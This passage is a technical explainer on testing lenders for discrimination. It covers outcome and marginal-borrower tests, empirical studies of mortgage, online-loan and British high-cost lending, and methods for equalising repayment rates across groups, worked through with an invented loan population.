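Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler test that also uses acceptance rates. The test indicates discrimination against a group if the lender accepts a smaller share of that group's applicants than of other applicants, and those it accepts from the group repay more often. Any other combination is inconclusive.

Suppose Group 2 has a lower acceptance rate and a higher repayment rate than Group 1, but its bar is no higher. If Group 2's applicants were safer than Group 1's, the lender would accept at least as large a share of them, which contradicts the lower acceptance rate. If they were riskier, those accepted would repay no more often than Group 1's, which contradicts the higher repayment rate. Group 2's bar must therefore be higher.

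The argument requires one group to be the better risk in a strong sense. As the probability of repayment increases, Group 1's share of the applicants at each level must only rise or only fall. This condition, called the monotone likelihood ratio property, guarantees that when both groups face the same bar, the better group's acceptance and repayment rates are both at least as high as the other group's.

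In the invented population, Group 1's share goes from 20% at a score of 0.40 to 43%, 40% and then 67% at 0.95. The small dip breaks the condition, but Group 1's rates are still higher or equal at every cutoff, so the argument holds. Gaebler and Goel found similarly small violations in real data, including data from an online lending platform. They then simulated decisions with known bars. When the combined test was conclusive, it was nearly always right, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group the decision-maker favoured. For lending, they had to estimate the risks from people who had received loans.

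The combined test often gives no answer. Under the common cutoff of 0.80, Group 1 has both the higher acceptance rate and the higher repayment rate, so the result is inconclusive. It would also be inconclusive if the lender accepted 200 of Group 2's applicants at 0.85, even though that would be a double standard. When base rates differ widely, only severe discrimination against the riskier group can raise its repayment rate above the other group's. The test also doesn't measure how large a double standard is.

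The 400-approval rule is on the boundary because the repayment rates are equal. Ferguson and Peters proposed a similar test in 1995, which Cozarenco and Szafarz develop further. In that version, equal repayment rates are enough to show discrimination if Group 2 is riskier and the lender accepts fewer of its members, because Group 2 must then have faced a stricter standard. The table compares the results for the two rules.

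| Comparison | Common cutoff of 0.80 | 400-approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average repayment | Leniency towards Group 2 (wrong) | Equal treatment (wrong) |
| Repayment at the margin | Equal treatment (right) | Equal treatment (wrong) |
| Gaebler and Goel | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Ferguson and Peters | Inconclusive | Discrimination against Group 2 (right) |

Counting ties is risky with real data, because Cozarenco and Szafarz treat any difference that isn't statistically significant as a tie. With 800 and 600 loans, the gap between repayment rates of 92.5% and 90% isn't significant, but the gap in acceptance rates is. If we applied their rule to these raw rates, we would find a weak bias against Group 2 even though everyone faced the same cutoff. They reduce this risk by adjusting for applicants' characteristics, but that requires knowing what the lender considered, and the outcome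 test was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Both versions can fail when a lender judges risk much better in one group than in the other. In the earlier example, the lender knew less about Group 2 because its members had short credit histories. It accepted 30% of Group 2, who repaid at 95%, and 80% of Group 1, who repaid at 92.5%. The combined test would indicate a higher bar for Group 2, even though the lender required a score of 0.80 from everyone.

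That example also shows that Cozarenco and Szafarz's assumption of first-order stochastic dominance is too weak. It requires only that the share of Group 1 above any given score be at least as large as the share of Group 2 above it. This is true in the example, yet Group 2's accepted borrowers repay more often. Gaebler and Goel add that when their stronger condition fails, the reason may itself deserve investigation, because a lender could ignore useful information about a group to hide discrimination.

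### When average repayment is enough

Average repayment rates alone are enough to test for discrimination if the groups would have equal rates under any common bar, for example because everyone the lender accepts is equally risky. Knowles, Persico and Todd proposed a model of police searches with this property, in which drivers change their behaviour in response to the chance of being searched until the success rate of searches equals the officers' bar. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* reports the objection that drivers would need to know exactly how likely a search was. For the model to apply to lending, borrowers would need similar knowledge of the lender's rule and much more control over whether they can repay.

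If a researcher knows which group is riskier, in Gaebler and Goel's strong sense, average repayment rates can be enough to prove discrimination. A higher repayment rate among the riskier group's accepted borrowers shows that the lender held that group to a stricter standard, but a higher rate in the safer group could arise with or without discrimination.

Experiments can provide stronger evidence. In *A Robust Test of Prejudice for Discrimination Experiments*, Martin and Marx (2021) show that average outcomes that meet certain simple conditions are evidence of prejudice, whatever the decision-makers had learned about the individuals.

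When a lender applies a bar to accurate estimates, accepted members of a group repay at a rate no lower than the group's bar, and rejected members would have repaid at a rate below it. So if rejected members of Group 2 would have repaid more often than accepted members of Group 1 did, Group 2's bar must have been higher, whatever the distribution of risk. Only an extreme double standard would produce such a gap, and the lender would have to accept some rejected applicants at random to detect it. Under the 400-approval rule, the rate is 61.7% for rejected members of Group 2 and 92.5% for accepted members of Group 1.

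## What repayment data on real loans show

In the 1990s, economists began applying Becker's outcome test to large sets of American mortgages. Their results started a debate about what can be inferred from default rates, and later researchers designed their studies to address that debate.

### The mortgage default studies of the 1990s

*Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance* (Berkovec, Canner and colleagues, 1996) compared defaults on nearly 220,000 mortgages from 1987 to 1989, all insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that mainly serves riskier borrowers. Among people who borrowed in 1987, 9.0% of black borrowers and 4.3% of white borrowers had lost their homes through default by early 1993. After the researchers adjusted for about 100 characteristics of the loan, the borrower and the neighbourhood, a gap of about 2 percentage points remained.

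The researchers assumed that lenders gave conventional loans to the strongest applicants and FHA loans to the next strongest, and refused the rest. A lender that demanded more from black applicants for a conventional loan would push some fairly safe borrowers into the FHA group. A lender that demanded more from them for an FHA loan would remove the riskiest borrowers from that group. In either case, black FHA borrowers should have defaulted less often than similar white borrowers. Black borrowers actually defaulted more often, so the researchers concluded that the data didn't support claims of widespread bias in mortgage lending.

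Quigley (1996), in *Mortgage Performance and Housing Market Discrimination*, accepted the study's figures but rejected its conclusion. The study compared average borrowers, and its results could arise whether lenders had equal standards, stricter standards for black applicants or stricter standards for white applicants. Adjusting for borrowers' characteristics reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because lenders knew things about applicants that weren't in the data, most obviously their credit history. Berkovec and colleagues estimated that leaving out credit history exaggerated the effect of race by as much as 40%, which wasn't enough to reverse their result.

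Their reply, *Response to Critiques of “Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance”* (1996), identifies two assumptions the test needs. First, anything the lender knew but the researchers didn't must be unrelated to race. Second, black and white borrowers who looked the same to the lender must have had the same true risk of default. If either assumption fails, black borrowers can default more often even when lenders discriminate against them, provided the discrimination is mild. Similarly, the invented lender turned away 100 qualified members of Group 2, yet its Group 2 borrowers still repaid less often than its Group 1 borrowers.

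Berkovec and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't proved the absence of discrimination. They also pointed out that if black applicants have riskier finances than the data show, a study of defaults will tend to miss discrimination, while a study of approval rates will tend to find it where there is none.

Two years later, *Discrimination, Competition, and Loan Performance in FHA Mortgage Lending* (Berkovec, Canner and colleagues, 1998) tried to get around the missing information by comparing local markets. Prejudice costs a lender money, so it should persist more easily where there is little competition. If lenders were prejudiced, black borrowers should have performed better relative to white borrowers in those markets than in competitive ones. The study found no evidence of this. Its comparison needs weaker assumptions than the original one, because missing information distorts it only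 if the effect of that information varies with competition.

Han (2001), in *On the Economics of Discrimination in Credit Markets*, raised a different objection. The studies of FHA defaults treated the terms of each loan as fixed, but a prejudiced lender may also charge minority borrowers more. In Han's model, this makes them default more often than equally creditworthy white borrowers, whereas Berkovec and colleagues expected prejudice to make them default less often. Han also warned against adjusting for loan terms such as the size of the down payment, because the lender can influence these terms and the adjustment may hide some of the harm.

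According to the model, either a higher rate of return or a lower rate of loss from default on loans to minority borrowers would be evidence of prejudice. Han could estimate only the losses on FHA loans. They were higher for minority borrowers, so the data gave no evidence of prejudice.

### Four causes of the same gap

These objections suggest several possible causes for a difference in repayment. In the invented population, borrowers repay at 92.5% in Group 1 and 90% in Group 2 because the groups have different mixes of risk. Suppose another group, Z, has exactly the same mix of scores as Group 1, and the lender accepts the 800 members who score at least 0.80. They should also repay at 92.5%, but any of the following would lower the rate to 90%:

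- **Inaccurate scores.** Members of Z repay 2.5 percentage points less often than their scores predict, so 720 of the 800 repay.
- **A lower standard.** The lender also accepts 67 of Z's applicants with a score of 0.60, and 780 of the 867 borrowers repay.
- **Higher prices.** The lender charges members of Z more interest, and the larger payments cause 20 more of the 800 to default, 15 with a score of 0.95 and 5 with a score of 0.85.

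The average repayment rate is 90% in each case, but other comparisons with Group 1 can distinguish them.

| Cause of the gap | Repayment at a score of 0.85 | Repayment at the lowest accepted score | Interest at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap (Group 1) | 85% | 85% | – |
| Different mix of risk (Group 2) | 85% | 85% | Same |
| Inaccurate scores (Z) | 82.5% | 82.5% | Same |
| Lower standard (Z) | 85% | 60% | Same |
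| Higher prices (Z) | 82.5% | 82.5% | Higher |

Comparing marginal borrowers rules out a different mix of risk between groups as the whole explanation, but distinguishing the other three causes also requires the lender's scores and prices. If the groups repay at the same rate at each score, the gap at the margin comes from a lower standard for one group. If they repay at different rates at the same score, the scores may be inaccurate or the prices may differ, and comparing interest rates helps to separate the two.

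Lenders can have several of these problems at once, and the problems may partly cancel out. For example, a score that is too generous to one group can hide the effect of a stricter cutoff for that group. Few researchers have had the data to measure every cause.

### Mortgages from 2004 to 2021

Elzayn and colleagues examined 39.3 million American mortgages from 2004 to 2021, using the matched records and the two-year definition of default described earlier.

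| Group | Loans | Default rate | Repayment rate | Median credit score, 2018 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.6 million | 8.3% | 91.7% | 694 |
| Hispanic | 3.2 million | 5.5% | 94.5% | 717 |
| White | 31.1 million | 2.3% | 97.7% | 751 |
| Asian | 2.5 million | 1.8% | 98.2% | 765 |

The loans fail predictive parity. Black borrowers defaulted more than three times as often as white borrowers, and with millions of loans in each group, chance can't explain the difference. Black borrowers also defaulted at a higher rate in every state.

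The gap between black and white borrowers varied from 2 to 13 percentage points over the period, and it grew sharply during the 2007–2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. The gap therefore depends on borrowers' later circumstances as well as the lender's decision. A lender could keep the same standards and still see the gap widen in a recession that hit one group harder.

Lenders also refused black applicants more often than white applicants. Because acceptance and repayment rates were both lower for black applicants, Gaebler and Goel's combined test is inconclusive.

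States with larger racial gaps in refusals also tended to have larger gaps in defaults, with a correlation of 0.66. If states differed mainly in how strictly lenders treated black applicants, larger refusal gaps would be expected to go with smaller default gaps, because stricter treatment increases refusals and reduces defaults. Differences in applicants' finances fit the pattern better, but lenders could still have used a double standard in every state.

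### Borrowers with one approval and one refusal

Researchers who identify marginal borrowers by their middling credit scores can choose the wrong people, because borrowers with the same estimated risk can have different true risks. Elzayn and colleagues found that black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers at every credit score. They also trained a model to predict default from many more characteristics, excluding race, and it underestimated black borrowers' risk by a similar amount.

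They instead looked for people who had sent nearly identical applications to more than one lender. If one lender approved the application and another refused it, the applicant was probably close to the cutoff. Suppose everyone in the invented population applies to two lenders, one with a cutoff of 0.80 and the other 0.90. Only applicants with a score of 0.85 get one approval and one refusal, and they repay at 85% in both groups, so the comparison correctly shows no double standard.

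The mortgage records don't identify applicants, so the researchers used an algorithm to group nearly identical applications. They checked the groups using the fact that nobody can take out two first mortgages on the same property. If the algorithm had often grouped applications from different people, many groups with two approvals would also have had two loans. From the share that did, they estimated that more than 92% of the groups each came from a single applicant. *Precision Without Labels* (2025), a later paper on the method, gives 92.3%.

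Among these marginal borrowers, black and Hispanic people defaulted more often than white people. For black borrowers, this was true in all but one of the 29 states with enough data. Taken at face value, the results suggest that lenders held black applicants to a slightly lower standard, rather than a higher one. This could reflect public programmes and industry efforts to lend to more minority borrowers.

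However, the difference at the margin has other possible explanations. Lenders may use scores that underestimate black applicants' risk, as the researchers' own model did. A lender could then apply the same cutoff to everyone and still accept black applicants who are riskier than others with the same score. Lenders may also consider profit or other aspects of a loan besides the chance of default. Differences in interest rates, which the study doesn't examine, are another possible explanation.

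The Philadelphia Fed's online guide to these measures adds that they work only if lenders serving different groups are about equally lenient. Suppose Group 1 applies to lenders with cutoffs of 0.80 and 0.90, and Group 2 to lenders with cutoffs of 0.50 and 0.80. The Group 2 applicants with one approval and one refusal then have a score of 0.60 and repay at 60%, compared with 85% in Group 1. Each lender treats everyone alike, but the comparison wrongly suggests a lower standard for Group 2. This is a serious concern for mortgages if black and white applicants tend to use different lenders.

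### Applicants who repaid

Elzayn and colleagues also used multiple applications to estimate how lenders treated people who later repaid. Among people who applied more than once, took out a loan between 2018 and 2021 and didn't default, black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely than white applicants to have had every application approved. Among those who defaulted, about 15% of both black and white applicants had had every application approved.

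Marginal black borrowers could default more often even while black applicants who repaid faced more refusals, because a lender that applies the same cutoff to two groups can still refuse a larger share of the people who would repay in one of them. In the invented population, the lender accepts 87.1% of the people who would repay in Group 1 but only 73.0% in Group 2. The 6-point gap shows that creditworthy black applicants had more difficulty getting approval, but not that lenders used a stricter cutoff for them.

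The estimate also leaves out anyone whom every lender refused, and people who apply more than once may differ from other applicants. Someone whose first application succeeds has less reason to apply again, so the sample probably contains an unusually large share of people with at least one refusal.

Elzayn and colleagues compared their results with what they would expect from a lender that judged each applicant's risk accurately and used one cutoff for everyone. In the middle column, "No" means that such a lender wouldn't generally meet the criterion, though it could by chance.

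| Criterion | Satisfied by a lender with one risk cutoff? | Satisfied in the mortgage data? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal refusal rates (independence) | No | No |
| Equal default rates among borrowers (predictive parity) | No | No |
| Equal default rates among marginal borrowers | Yes | No |
| Equal treatment of people who repaid (equal opportunity) | No | No |
| Equal treatment of people who defaulted | No | Approximately |
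| Equal refusal rates for applicants with similar recorded characteristics | No | No |
| Each group's share of approvals equals its share of the lowest-risk applicants | No | No |

The failures in the mortgage data differ in direction. Lenders refused black applicants more often, even after the researchers adjusted for income, credit score and other characteristics. Estimates of this remaining gap depended on the method, and the largest was more than six times the smallest. Yet black borrowers made up a slightly larger share of approved applicants than their estimated default risk would predict.

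The researchers conclude that lenders didn't base their decisions only on accurate estimates of default risk. This conclusion depends heavily on the results for marginal borrowers, so it doesn't show whether the lenders chose different standards or used inaccurate scores. Researchers can investigate these explanations more closely with data on a lender's prices and the information it used to predict risk.

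### Returns on online personal loans

Coots and colleagues had much of this information for an American online lending platform that approves and prices loans automatically. They compared returns on 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019. Loans to black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with between 8.3% and 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3%, compared with 9.1% for women. These figures suggest that black borrowers and men paid relatively low prices for their level of risk.

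The annual return, r, is the rate that makes the loan break even once later payments are discounted:

amount lent = Σ payment in month t / (1 + r)^(t/12)

The researchers added up the monthly payments from each group and calculated the return as if the group were one large loan. This return reflects the interest borrowers pay, the money the lender loses to defaults and the timing of payments.

Default rates were also higher for black borrowers and men, but default rates, unlike returns, don't reflect the price each borrower paid. Comparing returns can also reveal the problem in Han's model, where a group pays so much interest that its loans are unusually profitable even though it defaults more often.

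Small errors in a score can noticeably affect returns. In the earlier example, a lender that wants a 5% return charges 10.5% interest to borrowers with a score of 0.95. If only 94% of these borrowers repay, the return falls to 3.9%. That example uses a single payment and assumes that defaulters repay nothing. With monthly payments over three years, only a larger error in the score would lower the annual return by the same amount.

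The platform didn't share its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a new model with the same inputs, excluding race and gender. The new score failed sufficiency for both race and gender. It predicted repayment accurately for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers but overestimated it for black borrowers. It was also accurate for men but slightly underestimated repayment for women.

To check whether the platform's own score had the same problem, the researchers compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate. The platform charges more when it predicts a higher risk, so the interest rate works roughly like a score. At any given rate, black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted slightly less often than men. Because the borrowers being compared paid the same rate, higher rates for black borrowers are unlikely to have caused their extra defaults.

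Together, these checks make inaccurate scores a more convincing explanation here than in the mortgage study. Some uncertainty remains because the researchers never saw the platform's score and had to infer borrowers' race and gender. Differences in shopping around don't seem to explain the result, because loans to black borrowers and men were still less profitable when the researchers estimated returns as if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested.

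Adding race and gender to the model made its predictions accurate for every group. Coots and colleagues estimated how approvals and interest rates would change if the platform used this model.

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | −3 percentage points | +0.8 percentage points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian applicants | About +1 point | Almost none |
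| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | Almost none |

Correcting the scores would therefore help women but make loans harder to get and more expensive for black applicants. It would also widen the racial gap in approvals. These are predictions from simple models, and the researchers note that American law wouldn't allow a lender to use race or gender in this way.

As noted earlier, returns on existing loans can't show whether the platform wrongly refused other applicants.

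### Loan examiners in Britain

Dobbie and colleagues studied approval decisions at the British high-cost lender mentioned earlier. The average first loan was just under £300, with an annual interest rate of more than 600%. Of these first loans, 35% ended in default. Examiners decided whether to approve each application, but they couldn't change the interest rate or the amount. Differences between examiners therefore affected who got a loan, but not its terms.

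The company assigned new applicants to examiners in rotation, so the researchers could compare strict and lenient examiners. They measured each examiner's leniency from decisions about other applicants, so that an applicant's own result didn't affect the measure. An applicant's chance of getting a loan was 36 percentage points higher with the most lenient examiner than with the strictest. The marginal borrowers were those who got a loan only because they had a more lenient examiner.

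With two examiners, the average profit on a marginal loan is

(profit per applicant with the lenient examiner − profit per applicant with the strict one) / (share of applicants who borrow from the lenient examiner − share who borrow from the strict one)

In the earlier example, two examiners lend down to scores of 0.95 and 0.85. Suppose again that a repaid loan earns $1 and a default costs $4. In Group 2, the strict examiner lends to 30% of applicants and earns 22.5 cents per applicant, while the lenient examiner lends to 60% and earns 30 cents. The marginal loans, which only the lenient examiner makes, therefore earn 7.5 / 0.30 = 25 cents each. In Group 1 they also earn 5 / 0.20 = 25 cents each, even though the lenient examiner's average profit per loan is 62.5 cents in Group 1 and 50 cents in Group 2.

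Dobbie and colleagues applied the same idea to data from 2012 to 2014 on 254 examiners and 45,507 first-time applicants. Profit included everything the company earned from a borrower's first loan and any later ones. If examiners held a group to a higher standard, marginal loans to that group should have been more profitable.

| Comparison | Difference in profit per marginal loan | 95% confidence interval |
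|---|---|---|
| Immigrants compared with people born in Britain | £570 more | £230 to £910 more |
| Older compared with younger applicants | £348 more | £28 to £668 more |
| Women compared with men | £10 less | £262 less to £241 more |

Marginal loans to people born in Britain earned £197 on average, so those to immigrants were almost four times as profitable. This is strong evidence that examiners were turning away immigrants who would have been more profitable than some of the people they accepted. The evidence for older applicants is weaker because the interval comes close to zero. For women, the study found no sign of bias, but the interval includes differences of more than £200 in either direction, which is large compared with the average profit of £267 on all the company's loans.

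The researchers found much smaller differences between groups when they compared average borrowers instead of marginal ones. Someone who looked only at the company's existing loans would have greatly underestimated the bias.

The profit figures leave out the cost of making and servicing loans, which could differ between groups. The researchers also considered whether loans to immigrants and older people carried extra financial risk that might reasonably lead the company to want a higher return. They still found bias after discounting these groups' later payments much more heavily than everyone else's.

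The results were different for defaults on first loans. Among marginal applicants, immigrants and people born in Britain had similar default rates, as did older and younger people. This fits the examiners' incentives, since the company judged them partly by these defaults. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than other applicants who were equally profitable in the long run.

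This makes prejudice a less likely explanation. If examiners had disliked lending to immigrants, loans to the marginal immigrants they accepted should have had fewer early defaults as well as higher profits. The examiners' decisions also closely matched a rule for minimising early defaults, and didn't match one for maximising long-run profit.

The company would have had trouble rewarding examiners for long-run profit, because 62% of them left within six months. Dobbie and colleagues estimated that the company could have eliminated the bias and earned over 21% more per applicant by using a model that predicted long-run profit to choose borrowers.

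## What happens when a lender enforces equal repayment

If two groups of borrowers repay at different rates, a lender can close the gap by changing whom it accepts. In the invented population, 92.5% of Group 1's borrowers and 90% of Group 2's repay, so the lender can raise Group 2's repayment rate, lower Group 1's, or do some of each.

To raise Group 2's rate to 92.5%, the lender turns away 200 of the group's 300 applicants with a score of 0.85, which is the 400-approval rule from the section on discrimination. To lower Group 1's rate to 90%, the lender accepts about 67 of the group's 150 applicants with a score of 0.60, and 780 of the group's 867 borrowers then repay. In the table, as before, a repaid loan earns $1 and a default costs $4.

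| | One cutoff of 0.80 | Equal repayment at 92.5% | Equal repayment at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 accepted | 800 | 800 | 867 |
| Group 2 accepted | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| Lender's profit | $800 | $750 | $733 |

At a repayment rate of 92.5%, nobody gains a loan. Of the 200 people who lose one, 170 would have repaid it and 30 avoid a default. At 90%, 67 members of Group 1 gain a loan, but 27 of them default and end up in debt. Neither change gives Group 2 any extra loans, although it already had the lower acceptance rate. The gap in acceptance rates grows from 20 percentage points to 40 at the 92.5% rate and to 27 at the 90% rate.

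The lender's cheapest choice is 92.5%, which costs it $50 instead of $67, so a lender that cared only about profit and equal repayment would refuse good applicants from Group 2. This depends on the size of the groups. If Group 2 had more than about 1,333 applicants in the same proportions, refusing a third of them at 0.85 wouldn't be enough, and refusing two thirds would cost more than making bad loans to Group 1, so the lender would choose 90%.

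Both options require the lender to use an applicant's group in the decision. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) notes that even including race or gender in a risk model would violate American fair lending law. A lender that can't use the group could raise everyone's cutoff to 0.95, which equalises repayment at 95%, but 500 fewer people would get loans and profit would fall to $675.

Equal repayment rates also don't show how hard it is for rejected applicants to qualify later. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* trained models on loan data to equalise repayment among accepted men and women, and measured how much rejected applicants would have to change to get a loan. Rejected women still needed to change more than rejected men, even though the men and women in the data had similar default rates and credit scores.

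### Rejecting the safest applicants

Baumann and colleagues worked out the most profitable way to equalise repayment in general. Suppose the lender has settled on a common repayment rate, p. If it makes n loans, its profit is

n × (p × g − (1 − p) × c)

where g is again the gain from a repaid loan and c the cost of a default. With p fixed, the average loan earns the same whoever receives it. As long as that amount is positive, the lender wants to make as many loans as it can at that rate, and it can solve this problem separately for each group.

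If the lender accepted everyone in a group, the repayment rate would be the group's base rate. To raise the rate above that, the lender has to reject some people, and it rejects the fewest by starting with the riskiest. The result is an ordinary cutoff, though usually a different one for each group. To bring the rate below the base rate, the lender rejects the fewest people by starting with the safest, so it accepts everyone below a cutoff and refuses everyone above it.

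This can happen in a version of the invented population. Suppose a default costs only as much as a repaid loan earns, so the single best cutoff is 0.50, and Group 2 has 12,000 applicants in the same proportions as before. With one cutoff, accepted borrowers repay at 87.4% in Group 1 and 82.5% in Group 2. To equalize the rates without changing its decisions for the much larger Group 2, the lender has to lower Group 1's rate to 82.5%. Accepting everyone in Group 1 would lower it only to 85%, the group's base rate. So the lender accepts all 400 Group 1 applicants with scores of 0.85 or less, including the 50 with a score of 0.40, but only 400 of the 600 with a score of 0.95. Of these 800 borrowers, 660 repay, which is 82.5%.

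This costs the lender $190. The best alternative is a common repayment rate of 85%. To reach it, the lender would accept all of Group 1 and refuse 960 more people in Group 2, which would cost $202. If each group had 1,000 applicants, the same alternative would cost only $26, and the lender would have no reason to refuse its safest applicants.

Baumann and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three synthetic populations. A repaid loan earns 7 and a default costs 3, so the single best cutoff is 0.30.

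| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates of the weaker and stronger group | 0.58 and 0.60 | 0.39 and 0.60 | 0.39 and 0.60 |
| Size of the stronger group | Same as the weaker | Same as the weaker | A tenth of the weaker |
| Repayment rates with one cutoff | 0.65 and 0.63 | 0.51 and 0.63 | 0.51 and 0.63 |
| Weaker group: accepted scores | 0.27 and above | 0.44 and above | 0.37 and above |
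| Stronger group: accepted scores | 0.33 and above | 0.08 and above | 0.84 and below |
| Common repayment rate | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

In the first population, the weaker group has slightly more very safe applicants, so its borrowers repay more often under a single cutoff, and equalising the rates lowers its cutoff. In the second, the weaker group's cutoff rises from 0.30 to 0.44, while the stronger group's falls to 0.08. The third differs from the second only in the size of the groups. Changing the weaker group's cutoff now affects ten times as many people as changing the stronger group's, so the lender chooses a repayment rate of 0.56 for both groups. The stronger group's base rate is 0.60, so to reach that rate the lender refuses everyone in the group whose chance of repaying is above 0.84.

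They call a rule unfair within a group if it rejects someone while accepting a riskier member of the same group. Population 3 is the extreme case, because every rejected member of the stronger group is safer than every accepted one. A rejected applicant in that group could get a loan by damaging their credit record.

The second population's result, a stricter standard for the weaker group, is probably more common. Canetti and colleagues expect it in many settings, because a group with generally higher scores tends to have the higher repayment rate under a single cutoff. They found this pattern in the COMPAS data, where "acceptance" means being labelled high-risk, and equalising the rates gave black defendants the stricter rule. Baumann and colleagues trained their own model on the same kind of data. When they counted a wrongful release as ten times as bad as a wrongful detention, the best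 single rule detained everyone with at least a 15% risk of reoffending. When they also required equal reoffending rates among detained people, the best thresholds were 5% for non-white defendants and 27% for white defendants.

### When ordinary cutoffs are enough

Zeng and colleagues give a condition under which the most profitable rule never refuses a group's safest applicants. First find each group's repayment rate among accepted borrowers when the lender uses its single best cutoff. The lowest of these rates must be at least as high as the highest base rate in any group:

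lowest repayment rate among the accepted ≥ highest base rate

In lending terms, borrowers accepted from the weakest group must repay at least as often as the strongest group would if everyone in it got a loan. In the invented population, the strongest group's rate would be 85%. The usual cutoff of 0.80 meets the condition because borrowers accepted from the weakest group repay 90% of the time. A cutoff of 0.50 doesn't, because their rate falls to 82.5%.

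The condition always holds if no group's base rate is above the cutoff, since accepted borrowers repay at least as often as the cutoff requires. Zeng and colleagues therefore consider it realistic for lending, where defaults are expensive and cutoffs are high. However, a high cutoff doesn't help much if nearly all applicants would repay. In the mortgage data from the previous section, 91.7% of black borrowers and 97.7% of white borrowers repaid. If lenders had accepted 90% of white applicants, and at least about 38% of the rejected ones would have repaid, the base rate for white applicants would be above the 91.7% repayment rate among black borrowers, and the condition would fail.

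When the condition fails, a reversed rule is possible but not certain. Zeng and colleagues prove that the reversal happens when the stronger group is a small enough share of the population, which matches the difference between Baumann and colleagues' second and third populations. In the mortgage data, white borrowers outnumbered black borrowers by about twelve to one, so a lender forced to equalise repayment would more likely tighten its standard for black applicants than refuse the safest white applicants.

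Zeng and colleagues also provide an algorithm, FairBayes-DPP, that finds the cutoffs:

1. Train a model to estimate each person's chance of repaying from their characteristics and group.
2. Apply the single best cutoff, calculate each group's repayment rate and base rate, and check the condition. If it fails, stop and consider a different fairness measure.
3. Pick a trial cutoff for one group and calculate the repayment rate above it.
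4. For every other group, find the cutoff that gives nearly the same rate. This is quick because a group's repayment rate rises with its cutoff.
5. Calculate the total cost of errors, repeat with other trial cutoffs, and keep the cheapest set.

In simulations, the method made little difference when the gap between groups was already small, but it reduced larger gaps with little loss of accuracy. In the most unequal simulation, it reduced a measure of unequal rates from 0.113 to 0.038, while accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.8%. It also worked on data about incomes and reoffending and on photographs of celebrities, but the tests didn't include loans.

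A real lender would have trouble with the second step because it can't observe base rates. The invented lender can tell from its records only that Group 1's base rate is between 74% and 94%, and the condition requires a rate of at most 90%. The rate is that low if at most 80% of the group's rejected applicants would have repaid. This must be true if the score is calibrated, because the lender rejected only people with scores below 0.80. But the lender can't confirm it, since it made no loans to them.

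### Equalising both rates

The 400-approval rule meets only half of what sufficiency requires. The share of rejected applicants who would have repaid still differs between the groups, at 55% and 61.7%. Benger and Ligett show how to equalise the rates among both accepted and rejected applicants when scores take a limited number of values.

The analysis starts with the pairs of rates a lender can achieve in one group. As before, p is the share of accepted applicants who repay, and q is the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid. For a given number of loans, the lender gets the highest p and the lowest q by accepting applicants from the highest score down, using a lottery at the last score if it can't accept everyone who has it. The lender can also deliberately do worse by following this rule for only some applicants and deciding the rest at random, which moves both rates towards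 the group's base rate. When both rates equal the base rate, the decision carries no information about who will repay.

For each value of p, a group has a lowest achievable q, and the lender can reach any q from there up to the base rate. A pair (p, q) that works for both groups has to be in the overlap between their two maps, so the lowest q in the overlap for that p is the higher of the two groups' lowest values.

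| Common repayment rate, p | Lowest q in Group 1 | Lowest q in Group 2 | Lowest q for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 65% | 70% |
| 92.5% | 55% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| 90.3% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| 90% | 52.5% | 50% | 52.5% |

Sometimes the maps don't overlap. For example, if the lowest score in one group is higher than the other group's base rate, no common q exists. The lender can then satisfy sufficiency only by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone in at least one of the groups.

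Benger and Ligett show that the most profitable choice is always on the edge of the overlap. Their algorithm follows this edge upwards from the higher of the two base rates. Between consecutive scores, a simple formula gives each group's lowest q, and solving a quadratic equation gives any points where the two groups' curves cross. The algorithm calculates the lender's loss along each stretch and selects the option with the smallest loss.

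Take the pair p = 92.5% and q = 61.7%. Group 2 is already there under the 400-approval rule. Group 1 can match it only by having more good applicants among the people it rejects. Rearranging the identity for the base rate gives the share of the group to accept:

μ = (π − q) / (p − q) = (0.85 − 0.617) / (0.925 − 0.617) ≈ 0.757

The lender accepts about 757 members of Group 1, of whom 700 repay, and rejects 243, of whom 150 would have repaid. It makes 43 fewer loans to Group 1 than before, and it has to refuse some of the safest borrowers as well as riskier ones, because if it refused only the 43 riskiest, the rest would repay at more than 92.5%. The table shows two ways to do this, with rounded numbers.

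| Score in Group 1 | One cutoff | Lottery above the cutoff | Mixture with random decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 568 | 592 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 189 | 156 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Under the lottery, a kind of rule that Baumann and colleagues suggest, the lender refuses 5.4% of applicants with a score of 0.85 or more. Under the mixture, which is Benger and Ligett's construction, the lender decides about 5% of applications without looking at the score. Both rules give the same two rates and the same profit, $723 for the two groups together. Both also refuse some applicants with a score of 0.95 while accepting others with a score of 0.85. Sufficiency gives the lender no reason to choose one rule over the other.

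These rules make Group 1 worse off without helping Group 2, which still gets 400 loans. They only equalize the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid, at 61.7% in both groups. The lender still refuses half of the people in Group 2 who would repay, compared with about 18% in Group 1.

A lottery is usually unavoidable. With only a few scores, plain cutoffs produce only a few pairs of rates in each group, and the lender can avoid a lottery only if the two groups share a pair. In the invented population, no cutoff for Group 1 gives the same pair as any cutoff for Group 2. Benger and Ligett point out that nearly every point on the edge of the overlap is in the interior of at least one group's map, where no plain cutoff can produce it.

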